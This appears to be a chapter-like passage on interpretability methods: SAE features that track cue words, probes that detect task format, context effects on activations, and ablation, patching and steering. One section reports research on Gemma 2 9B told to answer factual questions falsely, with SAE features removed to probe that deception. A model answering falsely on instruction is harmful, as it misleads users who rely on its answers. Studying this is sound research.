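Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour cue words. In their model, the hidden state on a reasoning text has two parts. One is a cue, such as the trace of the word "wait", which always points in the same direction. The other is the varied content of the reasoning, which is spread over many directions and differs from text to text. The decoder chooses a coefficient zᵢ for each direction to minimise:

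squared reconstruction error + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. If the directions are perpendicular, the best solution moves each coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 in magnitude to zero.

Suppose the cue has length 1, and the varied content also has a typical length of 1 but is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. If λ is 0.4, every coefficient shrinks by 0.2, stopping at zero. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8, so the decoder keeps 64% of the cue's squared length. Most of the content's coefficients become zero, but about 5% are larger than 0.2 by chance, so the decoder keeps on average about 1.2% of the content's squared length. If the same content is spread over 400 directions, the decoder keeps less than 0.001% of it.

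The theorem shows that this loss happens in general. For a fixed penalty and a fixed amount of varied content, the share of that content that survives shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. A related result applies to SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

The theorem describes an idealised decoder that already has the right directions and only has to set the coefficients. A real SAE also has to learn its directions, and it may learn some for recurring steps such as comparing two cases. The theorem's model leaves out such regularities because it treats varied content as random. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

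The method of choosing candidate features also limits what the experimental results show. Ranking features by the contrast between two collections of text favours those that respond to any difference between the collections, including vocabulary. Using each feature's highest activation in a text favours features that peak on one word. The results don't rule out features that other methods would find, features that respond to both a word and the reasoning, or reasoning spread across many features.

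### Probes that detect the format of a task

Probes can also learn a cue that happens to accompany the label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation for some observations). With 250 problems of each type, the probe at layer 32 of 40 was 100% accurate.

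But each type of problem came from a different benchmark, with its own style and subject matter, and a probe trained to identify the benchmark was also 100% accurate. Sahoo and colleagues then removed everything in the hidden states that they could predict linearly from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

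The evidence doesn't fully support Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that format explains the whole result. The deductive, inductive and abductive problems each came from a separate benchmark, so removing what the benchmark predicted would also remove any genuine linear difference between types of reasoning, as they partly acknowledge. The experiment shows that the original 100% isn't evidence of a representation of reasoning type, but it doesn't show that the model has no such representation.

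A probe for instructions would have the same problem if its training examples were chat prompts and encyclopedia articles. Pairs such as "You must reply in French." and "You often reply in French." are much more similar in format.

Investigators can also check how well the text alone separates the classes. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) found SAE features that separated high-scoring from low-scoring solutions. But a simple classifier based on words and phrases also separated them, with an AUC of 0.84. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random high-scoring solution above a random low-scoring one, so 0.5 is chance level. A classifier using only length, whether the reasoning section was properly closed and whether the final answer was boxed had an AUC of 0.70, although this varied widely between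 test splits. The features may largely have detected whether the solution was complete, since 99% of the high-scoring solutions had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the others.

### Features that miss similar text

A feature's top examples show where it is active, but not how often it is inactive on similar text. Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the share of similar texts on which it is active. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 short passages on which the feature was active and asked for ten similar ones. A feature that was active on seven of the ten had a sensitivity of 0.7.

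One study tested features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features tested had high sensitivity, meaning they usually activated on new texts similar to their real examples. But among 1,347 features whose descriptions predicted their activations well, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. These failures were probably not due to bad test passages. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

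Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging 0.92–0.94 in those with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. One possible reason is that a specific feature can replace a general one, so that a feature for algebra is active and the one for mathematics isn't. An inactive feature therefore doesn't show that the model missed the concept. The tests left out rare features and those that needed a longer passage to become active, so these figures may not apply to features that depend on context.

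A feature with high sensitivity may still detect only a particular word. If all its top examples contain "watermelon", a model asked for similar texts will probably use the word again. The feature could then activate on all of those texts, giving it a sensitivity of 1, even if it doesn't respond to any description of the fruit that leaves the word out.

### Five tests for a word-linked feature

Suppose a feature's activation averages 12 on "must" in instructions and 0.5 in unrelated text. The table shows what to expect if the feature detects only the word and if it represents obligation.

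| Test | Example | Word detector | Obligation feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word in unrelated text | "lamp, must, river" | 12 | Uncertain |
| The meaning without the word | "I will reject any reply that isn't in French." | 0.5 | 12 |
| A synonym | "You have to reply in French." | 0.5 | 12 |
| A translation | "Vous devez répondre en français." | 0.5 | 12 |
| Another sense of the word | "The streets are wet, so it must have rained." | 12 | 0.5 |

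The value after rewording usually falls between the original value and the baseline, so it helps to calculate how much of the gap remains. If the value is 12 on "must", 9 on "have to" and 0.5 at baseline, the remaining share is (9 − 0.5) / (12 − 0.5), or about 74%. If the text doesn't contain "must", the investigator can use the highest value in the sentence, as long as the baseline is also the highest value in sentences of similar length.

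Another test is to put the word in unrelated text, but not in the first position, where a spike could affect the result. If the value stays near 0.5, the word alone isn't enough to produce the large value, and the investigator should look at the context. If the value rises to 12, the word is enough, but the "obligation" interpretation could still be right. "Must" usually expresses obligation, so a model might represent that meaning even when the word is in a list. In the Ma experiment, features that responded to inserted words didn't go on to the paraphrase test, though some of them might have passed it.

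If the feature is inactive on several passages that clearly express obligation without using the word, the label "obligation" is wrong or much too broad. Wang, Yang and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3.5-9B with five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. They selected one feature for each kind and set its detection threshold so it flagged at most 5% of ordinary documents. They then had a language model rewrite 100 passages of each kind without the usual cue words. The features from two standard SAEs, which process one token at a time, detected under 5% of the rewritten backtracking passages, no more than the rate allowed for ordinary text.

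The investigator also needs to check what a rewrite has changed. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports rewrites aimed at particular features based on their labels. For a feature labelled as detecting full stops and apostrophes, activation fell by only 1% on average, while the other active features changed by 22%. For a feature labelled as detecting forms of "to be", activation fell by 66%. If a targeted feature's activation barely changes, the label may be wrong, or the rewrite may have left the pattern in place.

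Replacing only "must" with a synonym keeps the rest of the sentence the same, so the result is easier to interpret than that of a full rewording. A feature active on "must", "should" and "have to" but not on "I will reject any reply that isn't in French" probably detects a group of related words. A feature active only on "must" is closer to a detector for that word.

Translating "must" tests whether the feature's response depends on the English spelling. If the feature is also active on the French "devez", it doesn't. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found features for grammatical concepts, such as tense and number, that were active across very different languages, so a shared feature for obligation is plausible. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model may know the other language less well or use a separate feature for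 it. The German "muss" is a poor choice because it looks so much like "must" that the two could share part of a token.

Another test is to use the word in a different sense. In "The streets are wet, so it must have rained", "must" expresses a conclusion, not an obligation. A feature that has the same value there probably responds to the word itself, or to something the two senses share, such as necessity. The context that shows which sense is meant has to come before "must", because later words can't affect the activation on that token. "It must have rained, because the streets are wet" is therefore a weaker test.

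*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on GPT-2 small with 1,112 pairs of sentences. In half of the pairs, a word had the same sense in both sentences, and in the rest its sense differed. The test checked whether the word's most active feature was the same in both sentences. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, that feature favoured words such as "flight" and "gravity". For the space between someone's teeth, it favoured "occupied" and "vacated". The result for "ball" was less clear, because when the word meant a dance, the top feature mostly favoured fragments such as "oons", which can complete "balloons".

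The features distinguished senses better from about the sixth of the model's 12 layers onward, so a value that doesn't depend on the sense at layer 2 may still depend on it in later layers. The test also needs the same-sense pairs. Minegishi and colleagues found that an SAE with random activations got the best possible score on the different-sense pairs because its top feature kept changing.

### What remains possible when a label fails

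A feature linked to a word may still be part of a real computation. A model may write "wait" just before it revises a plan, and a feature for that word could help start the revision. Ma and colleagues accept that words and reasoning are often linked in this way. Their tests refute the claim that a particular feature tracks reasoning across different wordings but don't show that the model can't reason.

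In the backtracking experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues also trained an SAE on hidden states averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. Its backtracking feature detected 66% of the passages without cue words, while the token-level features from the same layer of the same model detected under 5%. So the layer contained information about backtracking that the selected token-level features didn't track.

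If a feature responds to every use of "must" and to no other expression of obligation, "obligation" is the wrong label for it. The model may still represent the obligation through other features or on later tokens, and it may correctly follow an instruction that contains the word. To find out whether the "must" feature helps the model follow the instruction, researchers have to change the feature's activation and observe the reply.

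## Measuring how much the context contributes

A feature that responds mainly to the word "must" can still activate more strongly in one passage than in another. Suppose its activation averages 9 over many occurrences of "must" and reaches 12 in "You must reply in French." The token is the same each time, so the extra 3 has to come from the text before it. An investigator can measure how much the activation usually varies between passages, then change the earlier text to find what causes the difference.

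### How one word gets different values

The embedding of "must" is identical in every passage, so differences in its activations begin with attention. Suppose a head updating "must" in "You must" gives 70% of its weight to "You" and 30% to "must". If their value vectors contribute 10 and 1 in some dimension, the head adds 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3. In "They must", if the weights are the same but "They" contributes only 2, the head adds 1.7. In a real model the weights would change too, and the feed-forward blocks would transform the result, creating further differences.

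This movement of information takes many layers. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) tested it with prompts that name a starting month. Changing the activations on the month had the largest effect in early layers, while changing those on the last token did so in roughly the last third of layers. A value on a late token in a late layer can therefore reflect a word that appeared much earlier in the prompt.

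### Separating the word's share from the context's

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira compared frequent and rare words using the fact that the mean squared norm of a word's vectors equals the squared norm of their mean plus their variance. The same identity separates the token's contribution from the context's. The mean vector is what the token's occurrences have in common, and the variance measures how far they spread around it. Suppose "must" occurs twice, with hidden states (6, 2) and (6, −2). Both have a squared norm of 40. Their mean is (6, 0), with a squared norm of 36, and each lies at a squared distance of 4 from it. So 40 = 36 + 4, and the token accounts for 90% of the squared norm.

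But much of that 36 may not be specific to "must". If the average hidden state over all tokens in the corpus is (5, 0), most of the first coordinate is common to every word. Subtracting this average leaves (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the same calculation gives 5 = 1 + 4, so the token accounts for only 20%. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that the shared average makes up a growing part of the total squared norm as depth increases, so this correction matters most in deep layers.

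The variance remaining after the subtraction consists of variance between tokens and variance within each token. In BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, the within-token share rose with depth, so context accounted for more of the variation in later layers. The largest of these models had 355 million parameters, and the pattern may differ in larger ones.

Frequent tokens tend to vary more with context, but the figures for BERT's sixth layer show that this pattern is only rough. The shares in this table are calculated without subtracting the shared average, so they probably understate the role of context.

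| Token | Occurrences | Share of squared norm that varies with context |
|---|---|---|
| "his" | 94,718 | 38% |
| "had" | 56,623 | 46% |
| "because" | 8,484 | 29% |
| "once" | 5,022 | 51% |
| "jeans" | 727 | 19% |
| "winked" | 229 | 17% |
| "passes" | 118 | 46% |

"Passes" is rare but varies as much as "had", perhaps because it has several meanings. The measured variance tends to be too low for very rare tokens. A token that occurs only once has zero variance, so the formula would attribute everything to the word. With ten occurrences, the variance is about 10% too low on average.

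The same reasoning works for a single feature or coordinate:

value = average over all tokens + the word's difference from that average + this occurrence's difference from the word's average

If a feature's activation is 12 on one occurrence of "must", and it averages 1 over all tokens and 9 over occurrences of "must", then the 12 is the sum of the overall average (1), the token's contribution (8) and the context's contribution (3). A contribution of 3 from context is ordinary if the standard deviation over occurrences of "must" is 2, but if it is 0.5, something in this passage has an unusual effect.

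Investigators should remove spike tokens first, because spikes can account for nearly all the variance in whole hidden states. To handle dimensions that are large on many tokens, *Everyone Was Right* (2026) divides each dimension by its standard deviation before decomposing the hidden states.

The result also depends on how the investigator groups the tokens. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) grouped hidden states by the token that came next, and reports that 79–91% of the variance lay within groups in 13 of 14 models, and 69% in the other. Those percentages describe how much hidden states differ when the next token is the same, so they don't measure how much context changes the hidden state at a word like "must".

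### High values on "the", full stops and line breaks

Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, propose that articles, prepositions, punctuation and other very common tokens activate the features from the earlier text that best predict what comes next. If so, a high value on a word such as "the" may be informative even though the word has little meaning of its own. They defined these "function tokens" by frequency alone, as the 122 most common tokens in a billion-token sample, which made up 40% of it. The list includes "the" and the comma, but also "people", "time" and the digits.

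The main experiment ran about 5 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B and used SAEs with about a million features each. It linked a token to a feature if the feature was active on that token at least once. The table shows the share of features linked to the most frequent tokens.

| Tokens | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop alone | 23% | 51% | 37% |
| Ten most frequent tokens | 49% | 76% | 68% |

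These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because common tokens have far more chances to be linked to a feature. Suppose a feature fires at random on one token in 50,000. The full stop makes up about 2.3% of text, or about 115,000 of the 5 million tokens, so it would have a 90% chance of being linked to that feature. A word that occurs 100 times would have a 0.2% chance. A fairer test would compare 100 occurrences of the full stop with 100 occurrences of a word like "Tokyo".

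In a smaller but more direct experiment, Zhang, Lin and Li gave the chat version of the model two English prompts that asked for an answer in Chinese, one about the capital of Russia and the other about the capital of the UK. A feature for speaking Chinese became active on "Chinese", and a feature for the country became active on its name. Both features were active again on later function tokens, including the line break just before the answer. The line break was the same in both prompts, but the features active on it differed with the country.

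They also added features to that final line break in other prompts. The model normally answered "Japan" when asked where Mount Fuji is. It gave the same answer in Chinese when they added the Chinese feature, and answered "Russia" when they added the Russia feature. This shows that activations on a line break can control the answer, but it doesn't show that this happens because line breaks are common tokens. The model starts its answer from that position, so any token there would have to carry the information. They also chose these features for their ability to change answers from that position.

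Training may explain why function tokens would collect context. Zhang, Lin and Li trained an 8-billion-parameter model and measured its prediction loss separately for different pairs of tokens. Predicting a less common token after a function token was hardest, with a loss of 4.27, compared with 3.08 after another less common token. These losses are roughly equivalent to choosing among 72 and 22 equally likely tokens, respectively. The difficulty could lead the model to gather more context on function tokens, but the experiment didn't test this. Zhang, Lin and Li leave open how the tokens acquire this role and how later training to follow instructions changes it.

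Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with another method in *LLM-Microscope*. They trained a copy of each model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's hidden states. In the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns. The score doesn't correct for how predictable the preceding text was, which could favour some kinds of token. Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted common tokens from the input. On a test with long texts, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 38.8% to 35.9% without punctuation and to 33.1% without common function words, but was 38.9% without articles. Deleting words can also damage the meaning, so these drops don't show where the model stores context.

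Models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. They then copied the activation on the first full stop from one prompt to another, for example from the full stop after "Ben is purple" to the one after "Dave is nice", and asked whether Ben was purple. At layer 4 of a DeepSeek model, the answer matched the copied sentence about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but copying the activation hardly changed Gemma's answers.

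A high value on "the" or on a line break may therefore reflect the preceding passage, but it may also be a spike or mark a boundary. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists several SAE features whose labels describe only full stops and other sentence boundaries. To tell these apart, an investigator can keep the punctuation and change the passage. A feature for full stops should have similar values on the full stops in "You must reply in French." and "She teaches French.", while the values of a feature for instructions should differ.

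### Activations that count characters

Context can also affect an activation through information that no word in the passage expresses, such as the length of the current line. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model has to work out how many characters the current line already contains, because it receives only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

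They found ten features that respond to the number of characters since the last line break, each over its own range. In one prompt with lines of up to 50 characters, the word "called" ended at character 42. Two of these features were active on it, one covering roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other 45 to 65. The same word near the start of a line would activate different ones. Other features, active on the line breaks, track the width of the line that just ended.

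Attention heads in the first two layers count the characters in the line. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends mainly to the previous line break. After that, its attention spreads over the tokens since the break. The head in effect estimates the number of tokens in the line, multiplies by an average of about four characters, and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Different heads cover different distances, and their sum is more accurate than any single head. Five heads in the first layer explained 93% of the variation in the count, and 11 heads in the first two layers explained 97%.

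Later heads compare the count with the line width to estimate how much space is left. In the example, the count was 42, and the next word and its full stop needed ten more characters. The total of 52 exceeded the limit of 50, so the model predicted a line break. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that carries the count with its average for a different count, the model's prediction changed accordingly. Removing that part had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

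Gurnee and colleagues first saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but examples of text alone didn't reveal what each one did. They could tell the features apart only after wrapping the same ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Someone who pastes an instruction from an email with fixed-width lines could run into the same problem. If a feature's activation on "must" is 12 when the word ends a line and 4 when it starts the next, the feature may be responding to the layout.

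Unrelated characters can also disturb the count. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes, drew the attention of some counting heads away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Of 180 two-character strings inserted in the same places, most had only a moderate effect. The few that caused a large disruption mostly looked like code or separators. Adding a marker to a prompt to make a word easier to find could therefore change the activations under study.

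### What token-level features can miss

Some properties of a passage, such as its topic, are spread across many tokens. A standard SAE has to reconstruct each token's hidden state with a small number of features, so it may use them for details of the individual word instead. Averaging hidden states over the passage reduces the contribution of a single word relative to that of the topic. If a topic contributes 1 on each of 128 tokens and a single word contributes 10 on one of them, the averages are 1 for the topic and about 0.08 for the word.

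Wang, Yang and colleagues used such averages to train the SAE that detected backtracking without cue words. By their criteria, 34.8% of a random sample of its features were high-level, about twice the share for the standard SAE. They trained another version to predict the average hidden state of a neighbouring passage, which rewards information the two passages share. They tested this version on matching a passage to another from the same document, among 749 candidates, when the two had few words in common. The right passage ranked in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE.

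The backtracking comparison probably overstates the advantage, because the rewritten passages left out the words that the two token-level SAEs had responded to, which made the test especially hard for them. On the original passages, one of the token-level SAEs detected the most reasoning overall. The scoring method also affected the results. When Wang, Yang and colleagues averaged the standard SAE's features over 128-token stretches, it detected 31 percentage points fewer of the original backtracking passages but rejected 24 points more of the passages that had the cue words without the backtracking.

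A feature computed from an average is most useful when the features on "must" seem unrelated to the instruction, because it can show whether the passage as a whole carries information that those features miss. However, it can't show which token the information is on.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one element. To test the effect of context on "must", the investigator keeps that word fixed and changes something before it:

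- "Note to the assistant: you must reply in French."
- "Note to the professor: you must reply in French."

The word just before "must" is also the same, so a head that only copies the previous token can't pick up the difference between the sentences. If the value is higher in the first sentence, the feature may respond to requests addressed to the model. But any change of noun could shift the value a little, so the test needs a control pair, such as "professor" and "president", in which neither sentence addresses the model.

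One pair is not enough, because the effect may depend on the rest of the sentence. Suppose the investigator writes 20 versions with different wording and gets these averages on "must":

| Person addressed | Average value |
|---|---|
| Assistant | 12.0 |
| Professor | 7.0 |
| President | 7.4 |

Changing "professor" to "assistant" adds 5.0, while the control change adds 0.4. If the 20 differences between "assistant" and "professor" have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2 / √20 ≈ 0.45, so the 5.0 increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The control should also be checked pair by pair, since large differences in opposite directions can average to nearly zero.

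"Must" needs to be at the same position in both texts. Words of equal length can still split into different numbers of tokens, so the investigator should check them with the model's tokeniser. "Assistant", "professor" and "president" all have nine letters, so swapping one for another also keeps the character count the same, which matters for features that respond to character count, like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

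The amount of earlier text matters too. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) measured the variety of hidden states in Llama 3.2 1B at positions from 1 to 1,024. The variety increased with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, at later positions in deeper layers than in shallower ones. A short prompt and a long one therefore make a poor comparison, even if both contain the same instruction. Adding the same neutral passage of 50 or 500 tokens before both versions shows whether the difference of 5.0 persists in longer texts.

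"Not" usually comes after "must", so an investigator who wants to test the effect of negation would have to put it before "must" or measure a later token.

Finally, the investigator can change both the word and the context in the same experiment. Suppose the feature has a value of 11 on "should" after "assistant" and 6 after "professor". Replacing "professor" with "assistant" then adds 5 for either verb, and replacing "should" with "must" adds 1 in either context, so the two effects are separate. If the value on "should" is instead 6 in both sentences, the context matters only for "must". The feature would then depend on the combination of word and context, and the 5 points could not be assigned to either alone.

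## Testing what the activation does to the output

In the minimal-pair example, a feature's activation on "must" averages 12 when a sentence addresses the assistant and 7 when it addresses a professor. To find out whether the model uses that difference, an investigator has to change the activation and compare the outputs. Four common ways of doing this can lead to different conclusions about the same activation.

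### Why a large activation can have a small effect

Imagine that a model's preference for starting its reply in French instead of English depends on only two activations:

score = 0.05 × a + 4 × b

If an output score is 0.05a + 4b, where a and b are activations with values 12 and 0.5, then a contributes 0.6 and b contributes 2. Removing a lowers the score from 2.6 to 2.0, while removing b lowers it to 0.6. Although a is 24 times as large as b, it has less than a third of the effect because its weight is 80 times smaller.

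These weights can't be looked up in a real model. An activation passes through normalisation, attention and feed-forward blocks before it reaches the output, so its effect depends on the rest of the text. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an activation moves slightly, which gives a local version of the weight. But removing an activation of 12 is a large change, so the gradient can be a poor guide to its effect.

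### Four ways to change an activation

The table applies each method to a in the example, assuming that its average over all occurrences of "must" is 9.

| Method | New value of a | Change in score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −0.60 | Does the output depend on this activation at all? |
| Mean ablation | 9 | −0.15 | Does it matter that the value is higher than usual here? |
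| Patching from the "professor" sentence | 7 | −0.25 | Does the difference between these two prompts matter? |
| Steering by adding 12 | 24 | +0.60 | What would a higher value do? |

Zero is a normal value for most SAE features but can be very unusual for a residual stream coordinate. For example, zeroing massive activations ruins the output because later blocks depend on their nearly constant values. A small effect from zeroing an activation can also be misleading, because another part of the model may supply the same information.

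Mean ablation avoids the first problem only if the mean is close to the token's typical value. Delisle and Tan tested this on the direction along which a model's hidden states vary most, at a middle layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, fixing the hidden state's value along this direction at its average over all tokens raised the model's prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61. That average is far too small for the first token, where the value spikes. Using the average for each token's position in the text left the loss at 2.60. In Qwen-2.5-7B, even the position average raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, probably because later tokens also have spikes in that model.

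Patching copies an activation from one prompt into another. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) applied it to GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Munigety paired prompts that had the same structure but different names, copied one attention head's output at the last token from one prompt into the other, and measured how far the answer moved towards the other prompt's answer, where 0 means no change and 1 means all the way. One head scored 1.02, another 0.32 and a third −0.54.

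These scores aren't shares of a total, because heads can have overlapping or opposing effects. Patching also copies the effect of every difference between the two prompts. If the "assistant" sentence is also more polite than the "professor" sentence, the patch may transfer politeness.

Steering adds a direction to the hidden state or raises the value of a feature that is already active. It can show that a higher value is enough to change the output, but the model may never use that direction on ordinary text. Adding a large vector in any direction can damage the model's answers, so an investigator should try several strengths and check that the answers still make sense.

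### Features whose input and output meanings differ

Steering can also show that a feature promotes something other than what activates it. In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an automated agent separately described the text that activates each of 250 features in Gemma-2-2B and the tokens each feature promotes.

To test the input description, a language model wrote some prompts that matched it and others on closely related subjects that didn't. At least 80% of the matching prompts had to activate the feature, and at least 80% of the others had to leave it inactive.

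To test the output description, the agent raised the feature's activation in texts where it was already active and recorded which tokens became more or less likely to come next. A language model then marked the tokens that fit the description. The marked tokens' score increases, minus any decreases among them, had to make up at least half of the total increase in scores.

Both descriptions passed for 215 features. In 29.3% of these, the input and output expressed the same concept. One feature responded to construction materials and promoted words such as "mortar" and "limestone". In 63.7%, the two concepts were different but related, as with a feature that responded to "tourism" and promoted "Malibu" and "Kauai". In the remaining 7.0%, the two concepts had no clear connection. One of these features responded to "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst".

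That percentage depends on how broadly one defines a concept, since tourism and tourist destinations could count as one topic. Liu and colleagues sorted the features with help from a language model and reviewed the results themselves. Even under a broader definition, a label based only on activating text may not describe a feature's effect. A feature that responds to "must" might mainly promote "be", a common next word, and have no influence on whether the model obeys.

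What an SAE feature detects can differ from what it does to the output, because the SAE uses one set of weights to detect the feature and another to add its direction back to the hidden state. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compared both sets of weights with the model's vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, features that promote a coherent group of tokens were almost absent from the first layers but made up more than half of the features in the last. Features that detect a coherent group of input tokens were common in the first layers but negligible after the first third of the network.

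Other features act on attention. Liu and Deng used the weights to predict which features would steer attention in the next layer, then removed them one at a time. The attention each feature was predicted to steer typically changed 9 to 2,161 times as much as when they removed a comparable feature, depending on the layer and on whether the feature affected what a token attends to or how much attention it receives. Someone who looks only at which tokens a feature promotes could miss this role completely.

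### Moving a probe's score without changing the answer

A probe's direction can be misleading about which features affect a model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true or false. They used a probe that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly, and looked for the SAE features responsible for the model's answers.

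At the last token of the prompt, in layer 20, they removed 16 features at a time by subtracting their contributions from the hidden state:

new h = h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₁₆d₁₆)

Here f is a feature's activation and d is its direction. The table shows how the results depended on the method used to choose the features.

| Basis for choosing the 16 features | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
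|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe combined with activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High alignment and high gradient | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features best aligned with the probe accounted for 13.9% of the hidden state's norm, compared with 5.7% for those that also had high gradients. Removing the best-aligned set shifted the probe's score about three times as much as removing the other set, but changed half as many answers. So neither the amount removed nor the effect on the probe reliably predicted the effect on the answer.

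Activation size did help when combined with alignment. A feature contributes its activation times its alignment to the probe's score, so a feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.2 contributes 0.18, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 12 contributes 3.6. Ranking by alignment alone would put the first feature higher. The set chosen using both quantities shared only three features with the best-aligned set. Removing the set chosen using both changed nearly three times as many answers as removing the best-aligned set, and almost as many as removing the probe's whole direction, which changed 18.1%.

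Tiwari and colleagues point out that alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. This can't be the whole explanation, because the best-aligned features must have been quite active to account for 13.9% of the norm. Their effects may also have partly cancelled. The features were ranked without regard to the sign of their alignment, so the top-ranked ones could include some that favour "True" and others that favour "False".

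Cancellation did occur in a related test, which removed growing numbers of features with both high alignment and high gradients. The share of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features but fell to 10% at 126, because the last ones removed pushed the answer the other way. So a weak effect from removing many features together doesn't show that each one is unimportant.

The experiment also provides limited evidence about deception because the answers changed mostly in one direction. In a test on 800 statements, removing the 16 features with high alignment and high gradients changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so removing the features affected the model's answers but didn't make the model more truthful.

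All this evidence comes from one task, one layer and one SAE. The 0.8% is also a weak control, because the random sets matched the others in number but not in size and barely changed the hidden state. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two sets that removed 13.9% and 5.7%.

### How much of an activation the named features explain

After patching attention heads, Munigety trained a small SAE on the hidden state at the last token in layer 9. The case study had five stages: setting hypotheses in advance, extracting features, intervening on them, testing them on changed prompts, and trying them as monitors. Each of fifteen features responded strongly when a particular name, such as "Mary", was the right answer.

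The ten features with the largest activations explained 84% of the variance in the hidden state, while the fifteen name features explained 30.7%. Munigety concludes that most of the hidden state's content lies outside the features with a clear interpretation.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, though. Munigety chose the ten largest features separately for each prompt, so all ten were active. The fifteen name features were the same for every prompt, and usually only one of them would be strongly active, because each prompt has only one right name. It would be fairer to compare the name features with the single largest feature in each prompt, which explained 25%.

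The same problem affects the main ablation result. Removing one name feature reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by about 0.7 on the relevant prompts, from an average of 3.7. Removing all fifteen reduced the average lead to 3.33, and the model was still right on 98.4% of prompts. Munigety takes this as evidence that the model has redundant ways to find the name. That may be true, but on most prompts the test removed little more than one strongly active feature.

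A feature can keep most of its activation when a prompt is reworded but lose about half of its effect on the output. Munigety changed the sentences to the form "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a book to". Ten name features had average activations of 27 to 44 on these prompts, slightly below the 28 to 52 on the original ones. Removing a feature reduced the right name's lead by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.89 before the rewording.

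Munigety also found that more selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. This is weak evidence because, with only ten features, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

### How spikes distort the scores of SAEs

Delisle and Tan found that massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance in hidden states along one direction. An SAE can therefore get an excellent score on variance explained, a common measure of reconstruction quality, by reconstructing that direction well and everything else badly.

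Let w be the share of the variance along the dominant direction. The total unexplained share is then a weighted average:

U(total) = w × U(dominant) + (1 − w) × U(rest)

Each U is the share of that part's variance that the SAE fails to explain. In practice the SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so U(dominant) is close to zero and the first term disappears:

U(total) ≈ (1 − w) × U(rest)

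U(rest) / U(total) ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

If w is 0.97, the factor is 1 / 0.03 ≈ 33, so an SAE that explains 99.5% of the total variance leaves about 17% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. In GPT-2, w was 0.9685, which predicts a factor of 31.7 and matches the measured value. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor was about 890, which is why SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variance could miss 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

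Spikes also distort rankings of which features matter. Delisle and Tan set each SAE feature to zero, measured how much worse the model's predictions became, and listed the 50 features with the largest effects. They then trained the SAE again on the same data from a different random start. They counted a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in the second SAE. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of these 50 features failed to recur, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

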